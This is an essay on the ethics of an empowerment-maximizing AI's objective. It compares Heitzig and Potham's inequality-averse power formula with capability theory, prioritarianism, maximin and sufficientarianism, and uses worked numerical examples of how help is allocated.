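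The measure also handles Sen's malaria example well. He argues that eradicating malaria improves people's capability even if it doesn't give them more options. Suppose someone has ten possible goals, and malaria leaves them an 80% chance of reaching any one they pursue. With an exponent of 2 and no delay, they have 2.68 bits. Without malaria, they could reach any of the ten for certain, which raises the figure to 3.32 bits even though the number of goals is the same.

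Combinations of options are harder to measure. A single parent may be able to take a job or look after the children, but not both. If the list includes the job, the childcare and the two together, this parent has 1 bit of empowerment, while one who could afford a nursery has 1.58 bits. If the list leaves out the combination, both parents have 1 bit and the AI can't detect the conflict between work and care.

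Heitzig and Potham drop any judgment about which goals matter. Under a condition they call neutrality, a person's power depends only on how many goals they can reach and with what probability. For someone who can already reach nine goals with certainty, adding a tenth brand of washing powder or the opportunity to vote would each add 0.15 bits. Sen regards these as very different gains because he is concerned with lives that people have reason to value.

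Heitzig and Potham defend the omission on practical grounds. They argue that an AI would need a deep understanding of what freedoms mean to people to judge their importance, and they cite Robeyns on the difficulty of listing fundamental capabilities. Neutrality also protects people with unusual aims from an AI that has its own view of how to live. John Rawls and other liberal philosophers had a similar worry about Sen's approach, which seems to require somebody to decide what a good life contains.

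But neutrality can harm even someone with ordinary aims. Suppose a person can go to any of four places and, separately, watch any of 16 films. The places give them 2 bits of empowerment and the films give them 4, for a total of 6. An AI could raise the total to 7 by expanding the film library to 128 titles and letting the person lose all ability to go out. If the AI can't both expand the library and preserve that ability, it will expand the library.

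### Lists and minimum levels

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would rule out that trade. She lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that everyone is entitled to at least a minimum level of each, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so no number of films compensates for being unable to move about freely. By "control over one's environment" she means political participation, property rights and fair access to work, so the term is not a synonym for empowerment.

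Some critics think the list reflects the outlook of a contemporary American liberal more than a worldwide agreement. Nussbaum replies that she developed it through long discussions across cultures, especially in India, and that each society should debate it and set its own minimum levels. She has suggested that Finland may come close to meeting her demanding standards, but no country fully does.

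London and Heidari build minimum levels into their model of AI assistance. They define a person's real freedom as the set of lives open to them that meet every minimum. In their model, it is wrong for an AI to empty this set, however much somebody else would gain. To benefit the person meaningfully rather than trivially, the AI must also advance plans that the person values on reflection. They want the model to help developers and ethicists discuss a system clearly, and say they don't currently intend it to become a program for checking compliance automatically.

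They also let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of certain capabilities. But the level someone can reach depends on the technology available. If an AI lowered the minimum for a man who couldn't speak and didn't raise it again when a better speech device appeared, it would record him as having enough when he could have much more.

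Minimum levels don't determine whom to help first when a budget can't bring everyone up to them. If developers told an AI to maximize the number of people above the minimum, it would have an incentive to neglect the people furthest below it, just as a school judged by how many students pass has an incentive to neglect its weakest students.

Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. He thinks the people affected should choose which ones matter, through public discussion and democratic decisions. They needn't agree on exact weights. Suppose four groups think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as a unit of health. They would all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. An AI could act on comparisons like this one, where the groups agree, and refer the rest back to people.

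Robeyns proposed five criteria for making such a list. It should be explicit, its makers should explain their method, and its level of detail should suit its purpose. They should first draw up an ideal list and then cut it to what they can measure. The list should also include everything important, without items reducible to others. Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of deriving goals from what language models have learned would have trouble with the first two criteria, because nobody could easily read or debate a list that existed only inside a model. Drawing up an ideal list first would help developers notice what their system ignores. For example, a company that could track whether users complete tasks, but not whether they have friends, would have a record that it left friendship out.

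Asking people what they value can also identify capabilities that engineers might not think of. Ruger and Mitra describe research in which disabled students at two South African universities identified 11 capabilities they valued, including mobility and knowledge but also respect, having a voice, and being able to choose one's own identity. A restaurant that lets wheelchair users in only through the service entrance treats them as second-class customers, but it still gives them a table and a meal, so it may provide as many bits of empowerment as a restaurant with a ramp at the front.

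### Pogge's objection

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher in Rawls's tradition, objects that the capability approach is disrespectful. If disabled people receive more because their bodies convert resources poorly, society is in effect telling them that nature made them inferior. Elizabeth Anderson, who is sympathetic to the approach, shares this worry about explaining disadvantage by people's natural endowments. Both think that extra provision should instead redress unfair treatment. Failing to provide a ramp or a sign-language interpreter would then be discrimination, and much disability law already treats it that way.

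The philosopher Linda Barclay replies that a claim to more resources need not imply inferiority, only that some traits suit a particular environment less well than others. Very tall and left-handed people also fit badly into a world built for the majority, and few would feel insulted by a longer bed or left-handed scissors. On this view, Mara's low conversion rate describes the relation between her and a town full of steps. Barclay's reply seems right about the capability approach in general, but it doesn't excuse every policy based on that approach. Payments that depend on a medical label can still encourage people to see disabled people as helpless.

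Pogge also argues that a theory of fair resources can handle Sen's cases, provided that institutions account for the variety of human needs. Rawls had made this harder to believe by setting disability aside when developing his principles. Lowry (2018) argues that Sen's refusal to set disability aside lets him recognize more inequalities, and that a theory must be able to recognize an inequality before anyone can use it to judge whether the inequality is unfair.

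Some evidence suggests that resources alone are a poor guide. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, describes an analysis of Chilean household data in which income alone did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. This counts against using income as the only measure, but less against Pogge, who could include public services and accessible buildings among the resources. But the more resources he includes, the more he needs to know about what different people can do with them, which is the information Sen wanted to collect.

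Critics of Sen have noted that detailed inquiries into people's disabilities can be invasive, and an AI might make them continuously. The AI would also assign each person a number, and under an additive objective a low number would count against them. Pogge's worry about insult therefore applies more strongly here than to a government that asks about disability in order to pay a benefit.

Barclay's reply suggests that the AI would do better to store a conversion rate for each combination of person, type of help and setting, instead of one rate per person. Mara would then have a low rate for trips to buildings with steps and an ordinary rate for everything else, which would make it clear that the steps are the thing to change. Some help needs no personal record. For example, a video service can offer captions to every viewer without asking who is deaf.

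## Giving more weight to people with little power

The capability approach helps identify who has the least freedom, but an AI with limited resources also needs to know how much extra help to give them. One solution is to add up everyone's gains but give more weight to gains for people with less power. This makes the AI's objective inequality-averse, and the moral view behind it is called prioritarianism.

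### Priority, equality and maximin

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit defines the view as follows: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He starts with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit adds figures for how well off each child would be.

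| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the total is larger. A prioritarian may choose the city, if 1 unit for the second child matters more than 5 for the first. Utilitarians also often put badly off people first, but only because such people tend to be easier to help, whereas prioritarians give them extra weight even when they are harder to help.

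Giving priority to people with little power is different from valuing equality. Parfit compares badly off people to climbers high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A prioritarian likewise cares how badly off someone is, regardless of how others are doing. If a powerful person loses power and nobody gains, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the outcome is better in one respect, but a prioritarian sees nothing good in it. Parfit considers this "levelling down" objection to equality strong, though not decisive.

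Maximin is a more extreme rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, so even the smallest gain to that person takes priority over any gain to anyone else. Rawls defended a similar principle, but for a society's basic institutions, not for every choice about whom to help. Under maximin, Nagel's family would always move to the city, whereas a prioritarian would choose the suburb if the first child stood to gain enough.

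### Heitzig and Potham's weighted total

To combine many people's power, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI favors people with little power. Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. The AI tries to make the sum small, and the logarithm turns it into a score that rises as the sum falls.

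When ξ is 1, each person adds a penalty of 1 divided by their number of options, so someone with 4 options adds 1/4 and someone with 16 adds 1/16. A small gain in bits counts four times as much for the first person, because the weight on a gain halves with every bit a person already has. The AI ranks outcomes by the plain sum of bits as ξ approaches zero, and its ranking approaches maximin as ξ grows. If the figures for Nagel's children were bits, the AI would choose the city whenever ξ was above about 0.18.

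The formula is prioritarian, although Heitzig and Potham describe it in terms of inequality. Each person's penalty depends only on their own power, and taking power from someone can improve the score only if somebody else gains power.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions, or axioms:

1. The score depends only on how much power people have, and not on who has it. It rises when anyone gains power. People whose power is the same in two outcomes don't affect which outcome ranks higher. The AI must therefore convert each person's bits to a value, using the same curve for everyone, and rank outcomes by the sum of these values.
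2. Slowing down everybody's goals by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from each person. Only three kinds of curve meet this condition: a straight line, which gives the plain sum; a curve that rises ever more steeply, which favors the powerful; and one that flattens toward a ceiling.
3. Either of two further conditions selects the curve that flattens. The Pigou–Dalton condition, named after two economists, requires the score to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. The limited trade-off condition holds that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.
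4. If there is only one person, the power from two unconnected parts of their life adds up. This determines the logarithm outside the sum.

Another condition, called the disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the score unchanged. This also rules out the straight line and the steepening curve, because either would make the sum infinite if one person had unlimited power.

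The proof is useful because it shows that very few formulas meet these conditions. But it gives little reason to abandon the plain sum, because anyone who prefers the plain sum will reject the conditions that exclude it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights, which no amount of benefit to others can override, could justify them.

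The Pigou–Dalton condition also doesn't determine how many of Person A's bits the AI should give up for one of Person B's, which is the question that matters most for people who are hard to help. The condition covers transfers in which one person loses a bit and another gains a bit, but an hour of the AI's help taken from A doesn't produce an equal gain for B. The number of bits the AI should give up depends on ξ.

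### Protecting a person's last choice

Suppose some people have 1 bit each, enough for a single two-way choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the AI takes that choice away from one of them, no gain to k of the others can make up for it, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At the start, each of the k + 1 people adds a penalty of 2^(−ξ). If k is within the limit, these penalties total at most 1. Once one person has 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, and the others still add a positive amount however powerful they become, so the total is larger than before.

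| ξ | Number of others whose gains can never make up for the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | 8.6 billion |

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their earlier paper because it stops the AI from taking one person's last choice to benefit one other person. But the AI still counts the trade as an improvement if two others each go from 2 options to more than 4. In a service with a million users, this protection hardly amounts to a right.

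ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person against the rest of humanity. A gain would then count 8.6 billion times as much for someone with one bit less power than another person, so the rule would effectively be maximin. Small measurement errors would also have large effects, since underestimating someone's power by a tenth of a bit would increase their weight almost tenfold.

Setting ξ = 1 has a much milder effect on small trades between people with plenty of options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI could take one option from a person if it gave at least two to somebody equally powerful, or at least five to somebody with twice as many options. Under the plain sum, three would be enough for the person with twice as many options.

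### When people convert help at different rates

Heitzig and Potham's conclusion that their AI would usually split resources equally doesn't cover people who convert help at different rates, such as Persons A and B, but their formula does. A person who starts with k options and gains a more per hour adds a penalty of (k + a·m)^(−ξ) after m hours. In the best plan, one more minute must reduce the total penalty equally for everyone who is getting help. For A and B, this means

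A's options / B's options = (a_A / a_B)^(1/(1+ξ))

When ξ is zero, the ratio of their options equals the ratio of their hourly gains, as it did under the plain sum. A larger ξ brings the ratio closer to 1, but the ratio never reaches 1.

Person A has 16 options and gains 16 an hour, while B has 4 and gains 1. When ξ is 1, the ratio is the square root of 16, or 4. That happens to be the ratio they start with, so the AI helps both from the first minute and gives B four times as many hours. These are the results for a budget of 3 hours:

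| Objective | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's bits | B's bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| ξ = 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.68 | 2.68 | 7.36 |
| ξ = 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 4.12 | 2.79 | 6.91 |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.81 | 6.81 |

With ξ = 1, the gap between A and B stays at 2 bits, while the plain sum widens it to 4. Compared with the plain sum, B gains about two thirds of a bit and A loses about twice as much. Maximin still leaves a gap of 1.19 bits, because 3 hours aren't enough for B to catch up. Any ξ above about 2.4 gives B all 3 hours.

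The weights matter more if each hour adds a fixed number of bits. In the earlier example of two people who gain 0.5 and 0.4 bits per hour, the first person got all 10 hours under the plain sum, for a total of 5 bits. If they start with equal power and ξ is 1, the first person gets 4.8 hours and the second gets 5.2. Their gains differ by about a third of a bit, and the total is 4.48 bits, about a tenth lower than before. A small difference in conversion rate therefore no longer excludes anyone.

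Weights also change the result in the earlier example of switches for a person with a tremor. Of the three plans, the one chosen is equal time when ξ = 1 and equal bits when ξ = 2. Either plan would satisfy the version of Sen's axiom that requires giving the worse-off person at least as much help.

### When a little help does almost nothing

The weights can fail to favor people with little power if help works only in large amounts. Heitzig and Potham note that their AI will concentrate resources on one person if returns increase steeply enough. Returns increase, for example, when m hours of help give a person m² bits of power.

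| Budget | Penalties if one person gets everything | Penalties if they share equally | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.50 | 1.68 | One person gets everything |
| 3 hours | 1.002 | 0.42 | Share equally |

With one hour, an equal split would give each person only a quarter of a bit, so the AI gives the whole hour to one of them. With three hours, an equal split would give each person 2.25 bits, and the weighting is strong enough to make the AI choose it. The AI switches to an equal split at just under 1.9 hours. When the budget grows past that point, the person who was getting all of it gets only half, so a larger budget can leave someone worse off even with weighting.

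A larger ξ makes sharing more likely. With ξ = 4, the AI would split even the single hour. But splitting a very small amount equally may be a mistake. If two people each get half a course of driving lessons, both may still be unable to drive, so there is a case for giving one of them the full course even if the AI isn't trying to maximize a total. It is harder to say which of them should get it.

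### When one person absorbs the budget

The plain sum can neglect people who are hard to help, but a weighted sum can spend nearly everything on them. Once A and B are both getting help, each further hour for A comes with

(a_A / a_B)^(ξ/(1+ξ))

hours for B. A gains options 16 times as fast as B, so the division is as follows.

| ξ | Extra hours for B per extra hour for A | B's share of extra hours |
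|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| Maximin | 16 | 94% |

Critics of strong priority for the worst off have long raised this objection. In medicine, for example, some patients could use up a whole hospital's budget and barely improve. B at least gains an option every hour. But if B gained options 10,000 times more slowly than A, an AI following maximin would spend 10,000 hours on B for every hour it spent on A, and nearly all of its work would produce almost nothing.

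The objection is much weaker when ξ is moderate. With ξ = 1, the ratio of hours is only the square root of the ratio of speeds, so the much slower B gets 100 hours for every hour A gets. The objection's strength also depends on how many people are hard to help. If the AI serves 1,000 people like A and only one like B, B gets about 9% of the extra hours when ξ is 1, compared with 91% under maximin. Such a service could probably use ξ = 1 without much difficulty, but a service whose users were mostly hard to help would face a real conflict.

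The objection also assumes that the AI can offer only one kind of help. An AI that spends 100 hours on one person for a trivial gain has good reason to look for a different kind of help before giving up on them.

### Ways to limit the claim

The simplest remedy is to lower ξ. Communication engineers make an equivalent adjustment with alpha-fairness, a family of rules in which a single number, α, sets how strongly a network favors slow users. Applied to people's options, these rules produce the same rankings as Heitzig and Potham's formula, with α = 1 + ξ. The plain sum of bits, like proportional fairness in phone networks, has α = 1. Heitzig and Potham's choice of ξ = 1 corresponds to α = 2, and maximin is the limit as α goes to infinity. Lowering ξ gradually weakens the objection about people who take a lot of resources to empower, but also the protection for everyone else.

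A second approach is to stop giving people priority once they have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have less than others. If 2.5 bits counted as enough, the AI would spend 1.66 hours of its 3-hour budget bringing B to that level, then give the rest to A, for a total of 7.73 bits. Compared with ξ = 1, B would end up only slightly worse off and A considerably better off.

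But the result depends on where the threshold is set. At 3 bits, B would need 4 hours, which is more than the AI has, so the AI would either spend all its time on B or disregard B as unable to reach the threshold. Frankfurt's view also gives the AI little guidance about people who are all above the threshold. And as with Nussbaum's minimum levels, someone who can never reach the threshold can still take up all of the AI's time.

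Guaranteeing each person a minimum share of the help avoids this, because it limits what anyone can claim. If A and B were each sure of 45 minutes and the AI used the other 90 to maximize the total, A would get 2.25 hours and B would get 0.75. The total would be 7.95 bits, only 0.05 below the maximum. A guaranteed share is also easy to explain and check, since users can count hours more easily than bits. But the guaranteed time may be useless. Someone whose device needs five hours of repairs before it works gains nothing from 45 minutes. A share based on time also isn't adjusted for how little power a person has.

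Other philosophers would restrict which gains can count against each other. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, observes that many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. To fit both judgments, his principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, adds up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

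An AI that ignored claims too weak to count would not let a million trivial gains outweigh one person's loss of their last choice, which ξ = 1 would permit. Ignoring weak claims might also limit how much of the AI's help goes to people who are hard to empower. Suppose an AI could add 0.01 bits for someone who has 1 bit, or 3 bits for someone who has 10. With ξ = 1, it chooses the 0.01 bits. If the strength of a claim depended mainly on the size of the gain, the 0.01-bit claim would be too weak to count. The AI would still choose the 0.01 bits if strength depended mainly on how badly off the person was.

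Limiting aggregation this way brings back a cut-off. Suppose a claim's strength is the size of the gain, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A hundred people who would each gain 0.5 bits then outweigh one person who would gain 5. If that one person would gain 5.01 bits instead, none of the hundred counts, and the AI helps the one. The rule also violates the condition that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it, if adding somebody with a stronger claim to one side can stop claims on the other from counting. Critics have shown that combining two separate choices into one can reverse which groups win. Developers would find an AI that follows this rule hard to predict.

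Lotteries suit cases where dividing help wastes it. Parfit notes that when a good can't be divided, justice may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. The philosopher John Broome argued that a lottery partly satisfies the claims of the people who lose, because each of them had a real chance. For the two people who gain m² bits from m hours, tossing a coin for a single hour gives each an expected 0.5 bits, twice as much as an even split, so both should prefer the coin toss.

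Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same score whichever person gets the hour, so it provides no reason to object if the AI gives it to whoever asks first. A developer who wants a lottery would have to add one. The lottery could give people with stronger claims better odds, but the developer would then have to decide how strong each claim was. The loser would also still get nothing this time, and someone who loses repeatedly may find little comfort in fair odds.

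### Priority when the future is uncertain

The objections so far concern how much priority to give, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, reject prioritarianism itself. They think it treats choices within one person's life too much like choices between people. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, sets out their objection with a case like this one.

Tom is equally likely to turn out very badly off, at level 10, or very well off, at level 80. Someone who can't ask him must choose between raising him to 20 if he is badly off and raising him to 91 if he is well off. The expected gains are 5 and 5.5, so the second is the better gamble for Tom, and nobody else is affected. A prioritarian still chooses the first. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that it is reasonable to do what is best for Tom on balance, since he takes both the risk and the possible reward. But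 one person's gain doesn't compensate another person for a loss. They conclude that egalitarian views respect both facts better.

The objection has some force against Heitzig and Potham's AI, because their long-term objective also gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If all three of their aversion parameters are 1, and at a single moment one user is equally likely to have 1 bit or 8, the AI would rather add 1 bit in the bad case than any number of bits in the good one. A user who would gladly gamble on the good case might find such an assistant frustratingly cautious.

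Parfit replies by adding a second stranger, Ted. Either Tom or Ted is badly off and the other is well off, but nobody knows which. Helping whoever is well off gives both men the better gamble, yet Otsuka agrees that one should help whoever is badly off. Tom's odds and possible gains are the same with or without Ted, so if he can complain in the case with Ted, it is hard to see why he can't complain in the case without him. Otsuka could answer that with two people, the help is certain to reach someone badly off. Parfit responds that an effect worth producing for certain is also worth producing when it is only likely.

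This is a good reply to anyone who shares Otsuka's judgment about the case with two people. It won't persuade a utilitarian, who would take the better gamble in both cases. It also commits prioritarians to acts that are worse, in expectation, for everyone they affect. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) shows that such acts can increase inequality while lowering the total.

The weighted formula can recommend acts of this kind. Suppose two people are equally likely to both have 2 bits or both have 10. An AI could adopt a plan that gives 1 bit to one of them, chosen at random, if they have 2, and takes 1 bit from each if they have 10. Each person loses a quarter of a bit in expectation, and the plan makes them unequal if they started with 2. With the same settings as before, the AI still adopts the plan, because the formula gives much more weight to the bit it adds than to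 the bits it removes.

*In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that the priority view can escape Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, but only by giving up some of its opposition to egalitarianism. For an AI, a more practical remedy is a long-term objective that averages over uncertain outcomes without extra caution and sums power over time without extra weight on bad moments. Heitzig and Potham set aside this kind of averaging, though their axioms allow it, because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty. An AI with this objective would take the better gamble for a single user while still favoring the less powerful when it divided help between people. With many users, it is harder to separate the treatment of risk from the priority for less powerful people, because the formula combines everyone's power before it averages over outcomes. Where possible, it would be simpler still to ask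 the user which gamble they prefer.

### Who should set ξ

No one can determine the right value of ξ from data. Parfit says that the priority view doesn't specify how much priority to give the worse off, so "we must simply use our judgement". Whoever sets the number for a widely used AI would make that judgment for millions of people, most of whom would never have heard of ξ.

A developer could present the choice of ξ as a trade by asking people how many bits for someone with 16 options would matter as much as one bit for someone with 4. If the gains are small, an answer of 4 corresponds to ξ = 1, and an answer of 2 corresponds to ξ = 0.5. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. For Persons A and B, the lower answer cuts B's share of the 3 hours of help from 2.4 to 1.7, a loss of about 40 minutes.

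Another method is to have people choose without knowing whether they would be A or B. This makes the choice impartial, but it assumes much of what the method is supposed to decide. Parfit points out that self-interested people with an equal chance of being anyone will choose something close to the highest average. Applied to bits, that is the plain sum, or ξ near zero.

Companies have a financial reason to prefer a low value, since customers with more power often have more money to spend. Users whose control rises fastest would also gain from a low value, while those who are harder to help would gain from a high one. These interests are a good reason not to leave the decision to the company or its paying customers alone. Public bodies already make similar decisions and publish the weights so that people can object. England's health service, for example, gives extra weight to severe illness.

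A private writing assistant and a publicly funded benefits adviser might reasonably use different values. A user who pays for the assistant can expect most of its attention, while people who rely on the adviser may have no other source of help.

Any value of ξ above zero also gives people a reason to seem less powerful than they are. Under the plain sum, an AI that knew how much each person would gain would not need to know how much power they started with. With ξ = 1, someone who hides half of their options doubles the weight on their gains. With ξ = 3, hiding half multiplies the weight by eight. Skilled users with several accounts may be best able to do this, while a person with little power may not know that the AI is measuring power at all.
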